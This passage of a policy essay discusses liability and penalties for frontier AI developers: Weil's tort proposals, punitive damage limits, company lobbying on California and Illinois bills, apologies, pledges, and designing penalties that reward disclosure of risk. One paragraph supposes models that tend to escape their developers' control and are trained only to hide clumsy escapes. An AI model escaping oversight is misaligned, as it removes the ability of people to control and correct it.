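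Weil would also change the rules for ordinary compensation. At present, victims usually have to prove that a developer was negligent. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must by law pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a third element of his plan, which would require developers to buy more insurance as their models became more dangerous. An advantage of insurance is that a company pays the premiums before anything goes wrong.

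One objection is that companies would learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer might train its models to avoid clumsy escapes without removing their tendency to escape. Weil accepts that this could happen, so he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right condition, but a court would find it hard to apply because experts disagree about which precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe.

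Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue more broadly that liability can do only a limited amount about frontier AI and should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem. Liability does have the advantage that regulators needn't know the best precautions, since a company that expects to pay for a risk will look for them itself. But only a regulator can reliably stop a company willing to gamble that it will never have to pay.

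American courts might not allow such large awards either. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 900 times the compensation. Judges might accept a higher ratio if a statute set out the formula in advance, but probably not one that high.

Weil's plan also does less than Walzer wants, because the company and its shareholders pay the damages and the executive never has to admit doing wrong.

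### What developers have lobbied for

Lobbying shows how willing a developer is to let others judge it. A company may have good reasons to oppose a badly written bill, so the best evidence is which penalties it tries to remove and what it would accept instead.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have let the state sue developers of very expensive models for mass casualties, or for damage of at least $500 million, if they had neglected their safety duties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators amended the bill so that the attorney general could seek penalties for careless practices only after they had caused harm or an imminent threat. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had accepted more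 liability than its main competitors, but it was mostly liability that applied only after harm had occurred.

In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting AI developers from some lawsuits if they published technical information about their models, while Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed making developers liable for defective AI products.

OpenAI and Anthropic openly disagreed over an Illinois bill, SB 3444, in 2026. It would have protected developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety information and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore have shielded a careless developer from lawsuits over harm on this scale, while victims of smaller harms could still have sued.

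OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic backed a different bill, which would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that for highly dangerous activities the law typically ignores whether the company was at fault, so requiring proof of recklessness set "the bar very low".

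OpenAI changed its position in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes the company's written testimony that it did not support the bill's protection from liability and had been "silent" on it. This is hard to accept, because PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes the protection as the bill's central provision, and the bill's sponsor had called it an initiative of OpenAI.

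OpenAI also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a later version of the bill Anthropic had backed. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. It is the first American law to require yearly outside audits of large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Both companies have thus accepted more outside inspection, though inspection is not a form of punishment.

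Anthropic's draft federal bill could strengthen accountability in one way and weaken it in another. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could ask a judge to block a model before any harm occurred. But the bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, the kind of duties that fines in California and New York enforce. More encouragingly, Amodei said in November that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits.

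Congress may soon give AI developers another chance to support or oppose liability legislation. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Her party takes control of both chambers in January 2027 and is preparing legislation on company liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026). A chief executive who supported a personal penalty in one of these bills would come much closer to Walzer's demand than one who supported only a fine on the company.

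### Apology and voluntary sacrifice

OpenAI's leaders have apologised for the company's exit agreements and for being slow to report the Australian breach, but both apologies were for mistakes. An apology for racing would be stranger, because the executive would intend to keep racing. It could still be honest if the executive was sorry for endangering people but still thought the choice was right. Executives choose their own words and lose little by apologising, so an apology can't replace a penalty, though it can explain one.

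Giving up money is more convincing. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That promise covers a fixed share, falls on them personally and was made before any verdict on the race. But they chose the amount themselves and have not said it is a penalty for endangering anyone. It would be closer to a penalty if they gave the money to an independent fund for people harmed by AI and had no say in how the fund spent it.

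Other sacrifices are smaller or less personal. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a political group that supports AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. If Anthropic's seven founders hold roughly equal stakes, his stake was worth about 20,000 times that amount when the company listed. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Altman has floated the idea of OpenAI voluntarily giving shares to the government. OpenAI's existing shareholders would share the cost, and the government would gain a financial interest in the company it is supposed to judge.

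### Whether penalties would punish candour

Penalties could make leaders less honest about risk. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. An executive who publishes an estimate that catastrophe is 10% likely and keeps building has given prosecutors useful evidence, while one who never wrote down an estimate can claim not to have known. If only candid executives are punished, others will learn to keep quiet about the risks they see.

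This is a good reason to design penalties carefully, but not to abandon them. The law can make ignorance less useful by holding executives responsible for what they should have known, as it did with the DeCosters. It can also punish concealing a risk more severely than taking it. American competition law similarly lets the first cartel member to report the cartel escape criminal prosecution.

Suppose an executive who races would forfeit 10% of their shares after full disclosure and 40% if investigators found that they had hidden the risk. Disclosure is cheaper if

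penalty after disclosure < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment.

If the chance of discovery is 50%, hiding the risk costs the executive 20% of the shares on average, so disclosing is the better choice. If the chance is only 20%, hiding it costs 8%, and the executive does better to stay silent. To change that, legislators would have to raise the penalty for concealment above 50% of the shares or make discovery more likely, for instance by protecting whistleblowers and giving evaluators more access.

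But an executive who discloses the risk should still face some penalty. A cartel usually ends when a member reports it, but a developer can publish its risk estimate and start training the next day. To earn the lighter penalty, the executive should have to disclose the risk before the training run, while legislators can still stop it.
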